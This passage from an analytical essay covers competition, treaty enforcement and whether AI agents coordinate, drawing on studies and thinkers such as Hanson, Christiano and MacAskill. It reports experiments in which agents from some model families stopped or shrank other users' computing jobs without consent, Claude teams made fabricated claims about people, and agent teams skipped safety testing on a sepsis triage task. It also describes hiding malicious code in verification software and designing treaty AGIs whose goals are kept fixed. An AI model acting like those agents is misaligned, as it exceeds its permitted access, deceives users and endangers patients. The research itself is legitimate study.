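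Renegotiating would keep the peace, but it wouldn't stop the drift toward growth, since each new bargain would give more to the faster-growing actors. An agreement that held everyone to the same growth rate would do better, because each side's share would stay constant and neither could demand new terms.

### Deposits and jointly built machines

Assadi discusses several ways to overcome the two obstacles. For private information, cryptography might let a state prove one fact without revealing others, for example that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to retaliate. Reliable lie detectors could let leaders show how determined they are. AI assistants might help negotiators foresee the consequences of a failed deal, which the leaders of 1914 arguably failed to foresee. But better technology may also make deception easier, and Assadi sees no good basis for confidence about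 which effect will be stronger.

To address the commitment problem, Jon Hovi and colleagues propose that countries joining a climate treaty deposit large sums with a third party, which keeps the money if they break the treaty. Nobody then has to collect a fine from a country that has already decided to cheat. Peace treaties could use the same device. In the example above, A gains 30% of the prize by breaking the 60–40 split once it is stronger, so its deposit would have to be worth more than that. If the other parties have only a 50% chance of catching a violation, the deposit must be worth more than twice the gain.

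The holder of the deposit must also be safe from A, whose power is growing. Cryptographic escrow might remove the need for a trusted bank. Criminals already use escrow services for ransomware and other purposes, and Assadi thinks these services might one day be robust enough for states. But someone would still have to determine whether A had broken the treaty.

Bostrom and Shulman have suggested that rivals could jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement without taking further orders from either side. Each side would have to trust a machine that its opponent had helped design. Assadi doubts that this trust would be safe and describes a 2015 contest for programmers who can hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. In the contest's scenario, developed with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, inspectors use software to confirm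 that an object is a real warhead before its owner gets credit for dismantling it. The winning program looked harmless to readers but changed how much of the measurement data it analysed, so that a country could pass off objects with very little fissile material as warheads, dismantle them and keep its real weapons.

### Treaties that AI systems enforce

The most ambitious proposal gives the job of enforcement to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any work at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), argue that rivals who disagree about values could together design AI systems that pursue a compromise, and then give those systems enough military power to enforce it. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), describes how a single dominant power could make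 a constitution permanent, and adds that two countries could use much the same method for a treaty. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The two countries agree on terms and train an AGI to understand them and to have their enforcement as its goal.
2. They build every military and police AI and robot in both countries to obey the treaty, to stop anyone from building machines that would not, and to consult the treaty AGI when the terms are unclear.
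3. They store copies of the treaty AGI in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy it.
4. As the working systems learn and change, the countries reload the original version to check that the later ones still have the same goal. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means.

If this worked, it would solve the commitment problem. A could double its army without gaining any bargaining power, because the army would refuse to fight for more than the agreed 60%. B would then have no reason to attack before A's army grew.

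The scheme requires an unusual amount of verification. MacAskill says both sides would need to verify that all military and police AI in both countries is loyal to the treaty. A secret factory would defeat the scheme, so each country would need a complete list of the other's forces. Each would also need to know that those forces run the software it inspected. Inspectors would have to be able to read a system's goals from its neural weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, which MacAskill thinks future research could make possible in principle. The transition would also be risky, because whichever country converted its army first would depend on the other to follow.

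Finnveden and colleagues discuss how an institution could keep an AI system's goals from changing. It could often reset systems to a version it had already tested, or put the same question to many copies with slightly different experiences and take a majority vote. It could also question a system in thousands of simulated situations. If all else failed, it could forbid lines of thought that might change the systems' values, even if that ended progress in philosophy. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift from within. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably give advanced AI systems the intended goals.

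Much of their confidence, though, concerns an institution with no serious rivals. Such an institution can use slow and expensive methods to make its AI systems safe, because it can ban faster competing systems. Two competing countries cannot assume this, since the one that takes more care may fall behind. They could both agree to take care, but they would need that agreement before they had the machines to enforce it. If most of the world's powers did hand their armies to a treaty AGI that nobody could overthrow, the result would meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton. It would protect states from their rivals by taking away their freedom to withdraw and their chance to correct a bad treaty.

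Agreement would need less enforcement if the parties came to want similar things. Assadi notes that disputes about values may turn out to be disputes about facts, which better evidence could settle. Moral reflection may also, Assadi adds, lead people to the same conclusions. Greater wealth might help too, because people who have plenty gain less by taking more and so have less reason to risk a fight. But this effect of wealth depends on current human psychology. If competition favours actors who always want more, wealth will not make them easier to bargain with.

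### Whether AI agents will coordinate better than people

Some writers expect advanced AI systems to coordinate well enough that these obstacles won't matter. An AI might modify its own code so that it has to keep a promise, then show the code to others as proof. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent. If he is right, drift caused by failures to cooperate would be unlikely once such systems made the important decisions.

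Assadi is not convinced. If future systems resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their own workings no better than we understand our brains, and find them no easier to change at will. They might redesign themselves to be more transparent to earn others' trust, but nobody knows whether they could do so without becoming less capable. Assadi also points out that even actors who share all their goals may fail to pass on information or supervise joint work.

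Recent experiments with AI agents found failures of this last kind. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model from the AI company Anthropic. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

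Teams usually gave up more. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Greater capability therefore did not reliably make teams behave more like a single agent.

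Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, to discover that it missed patients, or to fix the problem when they did. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference. Reviewing one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system. The agents had no conflicting interests, so the study doesn't test bargaining. It does show that copies of the same model may not act as a single agent even when they share a goal.

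Being alike can even make coordination harder, because identical agents may all make the same choice when they would do better to spread out. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports experiments on groups of nine agents that all saw the same record. Giving each agent in a group a different number raised the average number of completed tasks from 6.00 to 7.25 for one model and from 5.04 to 7.25 for another. Two other models showed no significant improvement.

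Agents with different interests are a closer match for rival states and firms. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave several users a shared resource that could not satisfy all of them. They compared one agent that served everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages. The study covered five models and 77 scenarios in four settings. The scores below are percentages of the best possible result for two Claude models in three of the settings:

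| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Programmers sharing a queue to release code | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Patients sharing a clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls | 85 | 70 | 60 | 45 |

In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. More than half of the Claude teams' attempts there included at least one fabricated claim about a person.

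With the computing budget, larger teams had a problem similar to the one Olson described in large groups. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10%. This was probably not free riding in Olson's sense, since an agent that did nothing also failed to get its own user's work done. By contrast, agents from the GPT and Qwen families often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value, so the group's output is a poor measure of whether its members respected one another's claims.

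Messaging did not always help either. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams that could not send messages succeeded 81% of the time, compared with about 70% for teams that could, though both had access to shared patient notes. Much of the problem was how the agents understood their job. With better instructions on when to book urgent patients and how to use what they heard, Opus 5 teams succeeded 95% of the time, above the single agent's 84% without those instructions.

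These results count against the idea that capable agents coordinate well by default. They are weaker evidence about the stronger claim, because the agents could not inspect each other's code or bind themselves to promises, their users' requests left room for compromise, and no agent faced elimination if a rival cheated.

The remedies are more directly relevant to the choice between a central authority and an agreement. With the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues improved the Claude teams' results by adding a lead agent, even one that could only give advice. In the code queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead as with one once they all knew the release manager's order of priority. So a common rule can sometimes replace a central authority, at least among agents willing to follow it. But the release manager supplied that rule, whereas rival states would have to negotiate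 their own.

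## The view that good values can keep pace without coordination

Actors with good values would not need a negotiated rule if they could compete as hard as anyone now and spend on their values later. Carl Shulman made this argument about space colonisation in 2012. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later extended it to competition in general.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagines that humans control 99% of the world's resources and AI systems with alien goals control 1%. Humans can then hope to decide how about 99% of the universe is used if, for every strategy the AI systems could follow, an equally large group of humans could follow a corresponding one with about the same success. Christiano calls this condition the strategy-stealing assumption, where "stealing" means copying. Because humans don't yet know what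 they will want in the long run, the influence they gain has to be flexible enough for them to decide later how to use it.

Christiano borrows the mathematics from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In these games the players divide a fixed total, and the rules treat every player alike. Suppose a coalition of 90% of the players faces a rival group of 10%:

1. The coalition finds out how the rival group chooses its actions.
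2. It splits into nine groups of the rival's size, and each group independently chooses in the same way.
3. The ten groups now differ only in name, so each can expect a tenth of the total, and the coalition can expect nine tenths.

For any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total. A coalition whose size falls between these fractions is guaranteed less than its share of the players. For example, a coalition of 60% facing a united 40% can form only one group of the rival's size, so it can be sure of only half.

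Taylor does not prove this guarantee for minorities. Good actors with 10% of the world's resources can expect to keep about 10% only if the rest do not combine against them. If the other 90% is split among nine similar groups that compete separately, the good actors can copy them, and each of the ten groups can expect a tenth. But Taylor gives a game in which a majority combines and takes almost everything. Each player names a number from 1 to 1,000, say, and those who named the most popular number share the prize. If a majority secretly agrees on a random number, an outsider has only one chance in a thousand of guessing it.

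The real world would also have to resemble the game in several ways. Actors of equal size would need equal opportunities, whatever their goals. The total amount of resources would have to be fixed, which it isn't if competitors can destroy resources or use them up to get ahead. The copier would also have to know its rival's strategy and adapt that strategy to its own circumstances, since the best way to gather resources depends on where an actor is.

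Each group must also act as a unit. The 99% in Christiano's example have to form 99 groups, each as united as the AI systems it copies. The groups don't have to agree with one another, but the members of each group have to coordinate a good deal. Christiano thinks existing ways of governing joint ventures are good enough to keep this from being a big problem.

Christiano worries most about whether people can direct AI toward their own ends. If capable AI systems inevitably pursued paperclip production, building one would be a useful strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips. Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, adds that people may be unable to copy a strategy they cannot understand, and that an AI that defers to their mistakes will lose to one that doesn't. Christiano replies that people could give a general instruction, such as to make money and keep them in control of it. They would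 not need to understand every step, but they would have to trust the AI's judgement of whether they were still in control.

Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to use as a starting point.

### Expanding first and spending later

Shulman compares two civilisations that start colonising an empty universe at about the same time. One wants to fill it with happy lives, while the other is a growth-seeker that wants only to expand. The first can also expand at nearly full speed if it waits to create happy lives until there is nowhere left to go. Its probes need some extra instructions about what to do at the end, which Shulman guesses might slow them by one part in a trillion. After ten billion light-years, a probe would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or less than four days at close to the speed of light.

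In the growth calculation, too, the slower actors would have kept their 99% of resources indefinitely if they had reinvested as much of their income as the growers did. They would have had to cut their other spending by a third at first, but after about 42 years their faster growth would have let them spend more than on their old path. But how much they must reinvest depends on the most single-minded competitor. If a rival reinvests everything and grows at 5% a year, the others can keep pace only by spending nothing on what they value until the competition ends.

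The race therefore has to end, since in an endless universe even a speed penalty of one part in a trillion would eventually be decisive. Shulman thinks the race will end, because the universe is expanding and only galaxies within a few billion light-years are reachable. He also expects digital error correction to stop the probes' goals from mutating on the way. Wei Dai objects that some important decisions may not be able to wait.

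Hanson makes the opposite case in *On Evolved Values*. He argues that people who are content to use their resources for what they value now must accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a shrinking share of future behaviour. Shulman can agree, since the civilisation he describes puts expansion first for as long as expansion matters. Hanson accepted that logic in a comment on Shulman's argument, but added that following it takes a lot of foresight and self-control.

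If Shulman is right, selection favours patience, whatever the patient eventually want. In 2013 Christiano drew the optimistic conclusion that the future would belong to people who care about it, most of whom have fairly decent values. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, answers that fanatics care about the future too. Crawford uses the replicator equation, in which a group with share x and spreading rate f changes its share at the rate

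dx/dt = x(f − f̄),

where f̄ is the average rate for the whole population. Patient people who share Christiano's values start at 1% and spread at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics start at 0.2% and spread at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. The first group rises to just over 20% and then declines. By time 20 it is back to about 1%, and the fanatics have nearly everything.

Crawford assumes these rates and admits that a permanent advantage for either side is implausible. If both patient groups spread at 1.5, the fanatics would never catch up, and the group with Christiano's values would end with 83%. So in this model, patience alone doesn't settle which values win. The outcome depends on whether fanatics have some other advantage that their rivals cannot copy.

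### Defence advantage

Patient actors also need to be safe when they stop competing. If rivals can still attack, an actor that shifts its resources from weapons to happy lives may lose everything it has saved. A strong advantage for defence over attack would remove this danger without any agreement. Assadi suggests the Andamanese, foragers on islands in the Indian Ocean, as a precedent. For a long time farmers had no ships that could reach the remotest islands, so the islanders could ignore the farmers. That safety depended on other people's technology, and it disappeared when ships improved.

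Space may offer more lasting protection. Assadi notes that in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will leave groups of galaxies unable to affect one another. Before then, distance may help. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, quotes an argument that an invasion fleet's basic weakness is having to slow down when it arrives. Equipment at home can launch the fleet, but the fleet has to carry its own braking fuel. By the standard rocket equation for speeds well below that of light, a ship that must slow down by three times its exhaust speed needs about 19 tonnes of fuel for every tonne that arrives, and one that must slow down by six times its exhaust speed needs about 400.

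A missile doesn't need to slow down, so destroying a distant galaxy's settlements may take much less energy than capturing them. An attacker who wants resources gains little from destroying the settlements, but might still benefit from threatening to. If whoever arrives first can hold a galaxy forever, the race for unclaimed galaxies matters even more.

Nearer home, attackers may have the advantage instead. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that advances in military technology, logistics and surveillance now favour attackers in space. Goodman is writing about the US Space Force, whose problems may have little in common with those of civilisations in different galaxies. But any civilisation that reaches other galaxies must first survive a long period closer to home.

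Very little is known about any of this. The case for defence is based on weapons that present-day physics suggests, but the civilisations in question may be millions of years more advanced. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave perhaps an 80% chance that defence has the advantage, but Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are. Assadi thinks the long-run balance between offence and defence is unclear, and that even if defence has the advantage, people might not be willing to give up consumption now for benefits so far in the future.

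### Where copying fails

Carlsmith lists several advantages that good actors may be unable to copy. Growth-seekers are the hardest case because they want growth for its own sake, while other actors would bargain to avoid it. The remaining cases differ in how much damage they do and in whether an agreement could help.

A disadvantage does far more damage if it recurs. Suppose two actors each hold half of all resources. If one loses a tenth of its holdings once, its share drops to 47% and stays there. If it instead loses a tenth of its growth every year, growing at 2.7% while its rival grows at 3%, its share falls to 10% after about 750 years.

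To prevent value change, an actor that cares what its successors want may have to keep testing any that learn or redesign themselves, while an actor that doesn't care can skip this work. Actors that care could share the research needed for better tests. They would find it harder to get indifferent actors to contribute, since those actors would be giving up an advantage for something they do not want.

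Moral constraints are a handicap against rivals willing to lie, steal and kill. Crawford expects fanatics to be more willing to seize power for this reason, but also notes that people with better values may gain influence because they are willing to compromise. An agreement could remove much of the handicap. Even people willing to steal benefit from protection against theft, so both sides might accept a general ban on violence and fraud. The ban would need inspections and penalties, because the unscrupulous side would break its promises whenever it gained by doing so.

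The most competitive way to run an economy might involve great suffering or tyranny, and a good actor that copied it to keep its share would be doing what it most wanted to prevent. Carlsmith warns against taking comfort from the success of liberal societies, because a century of evidence covers only a few of the possible political systems. Banning such a system would reduce the growth of a rival that is indifferent to the suffering. If that rival wants resources for some further purpose, the others could offer it resources in exchange for accepting the ban, provided they could check that it complied.

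Having people to protect can make an actor easier to threaten. In Christiano's example, an AI that wants only paperclips threatens to release an engineered plague. Humans could not make an equivalent threat, although machines depend on complex infrastructure that may be just as vulnerable. In a similar case, a group with 1% of resources threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The holders of the other 99% cannot copy the threat, because they want the world to survive. A treaty against weapons that make such threats possible could work if each side has something the other can damage. Otherwise the side making threats would lose its bargaining power by signing, and the majority would have to disarm it or build defences.

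Persuasion may favour some values over others. Christiano suggests that people might be easier to convert to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to subtler values. Crawford observes that fanatical movements have often spread quickly in times of fear and uncertainty. Actors could agree to ban some forms of manipulation, but they would have to distinguish manipulation from honest argument, and those who gained most from manipulation would object. They might do better to prevent the crises in which fanaticism spreads, as many people already want to do.

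Finally, incautious actors can use methods that others think too dangerous. Suppose a shortcut carries a 2% risk of disaster each year. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one disaster is 64%. Cautious rivals have a good chance of outlasting the actor taking the shortcut if the disaster would ruin only that actor, but caution gives them no such advantage if it would ruin everyone. An agreement is most promising where the reckless actor has misjudged the danger, since it could learn from better information that slowing down is in its own interest. An actor that doesn't care whether the world survives has no such reason to agree. Christiano points out that a large majority can stop a dangerous minority instead of copying it. But the majority would have to coordinate to do that.

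## The view that competition should be left to run

A majority strong enough to stop a dangerous minority might also be strong enough to stop competition in general. Hanson thinks stopping it would be a mistake, because the institutions that held competition back would decay and bring down civilisation. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, does not oppose all restraint but is more hopeful about competition. Millidge thinks it produced human kindness and fairness and could produce something like them again.

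### Why Hanson expects restrained systems to rot

In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, Hanson points out that competition among firms, cities, empires and species explains most long trends in history, yet people usually picture a good future as one that somebody designed. He suspects that wealth has let people return to the attitudes of foragers, who decided by consensus and disapproved of open rivalry. But forager bands were too small to show what goes wrong with large-scale design. Complex structures lose their ability to adapt as they age, which Hanson calls rot.

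Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* takes its clearest example from software. Programmers start with parts that hardly depend on one another. Each later change, perhaps for a new customer or a new machine, ties some of those parts together, so the next change affects more of them and takes more work. Restructuring can restore some flexibility for a while, but programmers almost always end up discarding the system and writing a new one. Hanson thinks legal systems age much the same way, with occasional overhauls such as the emperor Justinian's simplification of Roman law.

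Individual organisms age and die, but life as a whole has kept adapting because new organisms and species take their place. An industry can likewise keep innovating if new firms displace old ones. A world government would have nothing to displace it. It would also have a reason to forbid settlements around other stars, since distant colonies could escape its control and start competing again. Hanson therefore expects such a government to confine civilisation to the solar system and then slowly fail.

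A version of this argument works even if states don't age. Suppose every state has a 20% chance of collapsing in any century, however old it is. A single world state then has about an 11% chance of lasting a thousand years, and about a 1 in 70,000 chance of lasting five thousand. If there were a hundred states and they collapsed independently, they would almost never all fail in the same century, and the survivors could resettle the land of the others. But states often don't fail independently, since one plague or one bad idea can reach them all. A hundred states can also fight wars that a world state might prevent.

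### The evidence on decay

Hanson's own evidence is mixed. Older firms grow more slowly but do not seem more likely to die. Innovation drops in industries that a few firms dominate, and Hanson blames intrusive, globally coordinated regulation for much of the rising cost of nuclear power. These last two examples concern weak competition rather than age, though a world government might well weaken competition too.

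The best support comes from *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes, Kemp and colleagues, 2023), which measured how a pre-modern state's risk of ending changed with age. The risk rose over the first 200 years and then levelled off, and some states lasted for millennia. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* reports that the sample covered 324 states over five thousand years and that a person's risk of dying, by comparison, doubles about every six or seven years. So states do become more fragile with age, but their risk doesn't keep rising as a person's does. The levelling off might mean that old states stop decaying, or only that the most fragile ones have already gone.

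Conquest ended many pre-modern states, so a world government, with no neighbours to conquer it, might last much longer than they did. But it could also keep getting worse for centuries.

AI officials might make institutions more durable if the methods that Forethought described could keep their goals fixed. Hanson doubts this. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he notes that software is already immortal, yet its values often change and it consistently rots. Even if the goals stayed fixed, the institution might lose its ability to adapt, because officials that return to an earlier version whenever they start to change may fail to learn what new conditions require.

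A better reply is that a world government could renew itself part by part. Old software rots largely because rewriting it is expensive, and AI may make rewriting much cheaper. The government could also let firms, cities and schools compete beneath it. Hanson acknowledges in *Dangers of Competent Governance* that governments often use competition at smaller scales, and he leaves open whether a very simple and modular world government would escape rot. The evidence gives some reason to expect large systems without rivals to decay, but it can't show how fast or whether anyone could prevent it.

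### Hanson's cultural drift

Hanson thinks something similar is already happening to human culture. He calls it "cultural drift": norms become less adaptive because selection is too weak to correct them, which is nearly the opposite of competitive drift. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that a culture stays well adapted only if there is enough variety and selection to keep up with changes in its surroundings and in its own norms. Three centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease removed those with harmful customs. Now a single elite culture influences norms almost everywhere, activists change those norms quickly, and cultures hardly ever die. Technology and business methods still improve because people can easily try new ones, but norms about family or education are harder for anyone to change alone.

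His main evidence is that birth rates have fallen in a time of peace and plenty. If present trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to shrink and innovation to stop. Insular religious groups such as the Amish, who have been doubling every twenty years, would then take over. A group of 300,000 that kept up this rate would number almost 10 billion after three centuries.

Some of the fall may be due to Bostrom's explanation that human desires have not yet adapted to modern conditions. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, Hanson accepts that old habits misfire in this way, but estimates that cultures now take about 5.5 times as long to correct the problem. This number deserves little weight, since he got it by asking five language models. One reader objects that if fertile groups are growing, selection is working just as Hanson wants. Hanson answers in *Our Big Oops* that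 this kind of selection takes centuries, and that the winners would probably grow rich and start drifting too.

Hanson concludes that values last only as part of a way of life that can compete, because "maladaptive lineages go away". A habit can still spread for a while even if it isn't part of such a way of life. In *On Evolved Values*, he imagines people who make the colour purple more popular but leave fewer successors than their rivals. Purple eventually declines along with its promoters. On this view, someone who wants open inquiry to survive should combine it with habits that help its supporters multiply.

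But selection also acts on the parts of a package. If open inquiry costs a group one percentage point of growth, a group with the same habits but without the inquiry will outgrow it, as in the calculation with 3% and 2% growth. Hanson's advice therefore protects only values that help their holders compete or that are very hard to separate from something that does. He accepts much of this. He predicts that with enough further evolution our descendants will simply want more descendants, and he calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. *More On Evolved Values* revises the prediction slightly, adding that they may not admit this aim even to themselves, because the conscious mind works like a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression.

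Hanson hopes that markets will restore selection among AI systems before civilisation declines. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he writes that this could fail if people love AIs enough to protect them from markets or fear them enough to tie them to human culture. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* describes strict human control of digital minds as a neglected downside of AI safety efforts. A reader of the earlier post replies that the meaning of "adaptive" is shifting here. A culture may be good at spreading, at helping its members have children or at making money for an owner, and modern capitalism seems to make money partly at the expense of people having children. An AI culture could be extremely profitable and preserve nothing that people value.

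### How competition could produce kindness

Millidge thinks more of what people value will turn out to be useful. In the talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (San Diego, December 2025), Millidge answers Alexander's claim that fierce competition strips values away by arguing that such competition produced humans, who have values. People who work together can defeat people who fight alone, so selection favoured whatever held groups together. Affection makes people reliable partners, curiosity leads them to explore, and anger makes them punish cheats. Even envy helps, by turning people against anyone who becomes too powerful. Cultures later developed these drives into ideas that parents could teach, such as duty and justice. Many other animals have similar drives, and cooperation has evolved independently many times, so Millidge thinks AI societies might develop them too.

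Millidge also doesn't expect competition to make everything the same. Plankton compete fiercely in largely uniform water, yet no single species has replaced the rest. An organism that spends energy on one ability has less for others, and each new species creates openings for more. As a species becomes common, others gain more by specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection because a type's success depends on how common it is.

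A change to the growth calculation shows the effect. Let x be the growers' share of all resources. They still grow one percentage point faster than everyone else when they are rare, but now their rivals learn to exploit them as they spread, and the advantage falls to 1 − 2x points. Their share then changes each year by roughly

0.01 × x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

This is positive when growers hold less than half of all resources and negative when they hold more. An even split is therefore a stable equilibrium, and the slower actors keep half of all resources indefinitely. Here the growers' position worsens as they spread, whereas in the earlier example with weakening penalties it improved, which made the 30% mark a tipping point.

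But the counter-strategies have to be strong enough. If the growers' advantage only fell from one point to half a point as they spread, they would still end up with nearly everything. A stable mixture also may not contain anything valuable. Frequency-dependent selection preserves parasites as readily as their hosts, and plankton, as Millidge admits, presumably have no values at all.

### The conditions for cooperative values

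Millidge does not think competition always favours cooperation. It does so under certain conditions, and AI societies might break any of them:

| Condition | Why it favours cooperation | How AI societies might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any one member | One system may become stronger than all the others combined |
| Gains from trade | Partners are worth more than victims | Systems that each want only one thing may have little to trade |
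| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | Systems that merge or split may leave no lasting individual to have a reputation |
| Communication | Partners can make plans and settle disputes | Minds that share their thoughts directly may become one mind |
| Limited computation | Following a rule against theft is easier than judging every case | A system may be able to calculate exactly when theft pays |

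Some of these changes could produce more cooperation than humans have ever managed. AI systems may have longer memories and may be able to inspect one another so closely that deception becomes impossible. But honesty and justice exist largely because people can cheat. Millidge thinks many human values might disappear among agents that can't, though the result might still be good.

Minds could also merge into a singleton. Millidge considers this quite possible and expects that it would be permanent. Such a mind might have broader values than one built by a single developer, because it would have to offer something to every mind that joined. For example, a mind that doesn't care about paperclips wouldn't join one that cares only about paperclips. But the need to attract members would protect only those with something to contribute.

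Hanson's reading of history is darker than Millidge's. He thinks foragers evolved mainly by pretending to serve the whole band while plotting with allies, and that war contributed most to cultural change among farmers, whose religions came to support war. Selection can reward both kindness inside a group and ruthlessness towards outsiders, since both help the group win. Carlsmith also doubts that the usefulness of cooperation gives anyone a reason to be kind to the weak.

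That matters because humans may soon be the weak ones. States and firms have needed people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, which gave them a selfish reason to keep people healthy and educated. Machines that did all this work better would remove that reason. Human values also developed among creatures that could not copy themselves and could be overpowered by a few neighbours, so the history of those values is limited evidence about what competition would favour among AI systems.

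Millidge replies that people can still influence the starting population. If most AI systems have values that overlap with human ones, they will have strong incentives to unite against one that wants only paperclips. Millidge also suggests connecting human brains to computers so that people can take part in the AI economy. Both proposals rely on deliberate design to create the right conditions and on competition to maintain them. Hanson instead replies that today's shared values are already changing fast and would also change under a world government. He expects a more competitive society to keep some norms against the worst harms, and with luck some of what people now cherish.

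### How bad a world of growth-seekers would be

If these hopes fail and growth-seekers win, Carlsmith thinks the result might be less bleak than the future without consciousness or without joy that Bostrom imagines. Growth-seekers that want to reach other galaxies have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent and keep learning. They would also be conscious if every mind that can model itself is conscious, but nobody knows whether that is true. Their world might also be as varied as an ecosystem, though it would still have wars.

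Carlsmith is less confident about pleasure and beauty. A gazelle is both efficient and beautiful, but efficient things like missiles and factories are mostly not beautiful. The general worry is that two things that go together under ordinary conditions can separate once something optimises hard for only one of them.

Friendship offers a simple illustration. Suppose people have ten hours a day to divide between work and friends, and friends make them more productive by sharing ideas. With f hours of friendship, a person's output is

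(10 − f) × (1 + f/4).

Someone with no friends produces 10 units, and someone who spends three hours with friends produces 12.25. Among people who spend up to three hours with friends, those who spend more time produce more. But output peaks at three hours, so competition pushes everyone towards that number, including those who would prefer five. If a machine provides all the useful ideas that three hours of friendship used to provide, and friends add nothing further, someone with no friends produces 17.5 units. Each hour with friends then reduces output by 1.75 units, so competition pushes time with friends towards zero.

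Consciousness and love would also survive if nothing else could serve the same functions using fewer resources, but a future with redesigned minds would contain many more possible substitutes than the past did. Carlsmith thinks people should not simply let unlimited competition happen, because it would plausibly be very bad.

### A judgement of value and a forecast

People can agree about all these mechanisms and still disagree about what to do. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases a debate between Hanson and Katja Grace, an AI researcher. Grace thinks it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produce nothing she considers good. Hanson answers that values have changed a great deal throughout history and that we should expect them to keep changing. That is a good reason to expect strange descendants, but it doesn't show that their success would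 be good. Someone who would be content with any thriving descendants has little reason to accept restraint, but someone who cares whether they are conscious may lose a great deal without it.

The forecast about decay matters even to people who share Grace's values, because if restrained systems always decay, restraint sacrifices growth and only postpones the result it was meant to prevent. MacAskill wants institutions that limit competition long enough for people to reflect on their values. Hanson replies that any power strong enough to limit competition this way might fix values in place sooner than competition would. He also expects a civilisation that stops evolving to meet alien rivals in about a billion years, though Carlsmith suspects that no aliens are within reach.

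Yet Hanson does not oppose all strong government. He invented futarchy, a system in which people choose goals and use betting markets to pick the policies most likely to achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he argues that a large futarchy with an ambitious enough goal might be just what humanity needs to reach the stars. A world futarchy that aimed only to preserve itself and please its residents could be a disaster, suppressing every rival while humanity comfortably declined towards extinction. So he disagrees with Bostrom partly about what a powerful government would aim for, not only about whether it would last.

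Hanson's case is weaker against agreements among independent states, because the other members can outgrow one that decays, and states can leave or replace a bad treaty. But he notes that officials in many countries already avoid straying far from a global consensus on medicine, finance and nuclear power. An agreement that made states alike in everything would remove the variety he wants to protect, even if every state kept its own army, while one that restricted only a few dangerous practices would leave them free to compete in everything else.

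## When mutual restraint pays in repeated games and races

Whether an agreement to give up a few dangerous practices can last depends partly on how often the parties deal with one another. The two firms in the payoff table near the start raced because they met only once. If they meet repeatedly, each can punish the other later for racing now, so holding back can be in each firm's own interest.

### The condition for restraint in a repeated game

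Game theorists use a letter for each payoff in that table. A firm gets T, the temptation, if it races while the other holds back (5 here). Each firm gets R, the reward, if both hold back (3), and P, the punishment, if both race (1). δ is again the discount factor, the present value of one unit of payoff in the next round, which depends on both patience and the chance that there will be a next round. A firm that values the next round at 95% of this one, and expects a 5% chance that the rivalry will end first, has a δ of about 0.9.

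Suppose each firm holds back until the other races, and then races forever. A firm that keeps holding back gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that cheats gets T once and P in every later round. Holding back is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the figures in the table, δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5.

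This assumes that the victim notices at once. If cheating goes unseen for L rounds, the cheat collects T in each of them, and the condition becomes

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With δ at 0.9, the agreement survives a lag of six rounds, since 0.9^6 is 0.53, but not seven, since 0.9^7 is 0.48. With δ at 0.8, it survives a lag of at most three rounds.

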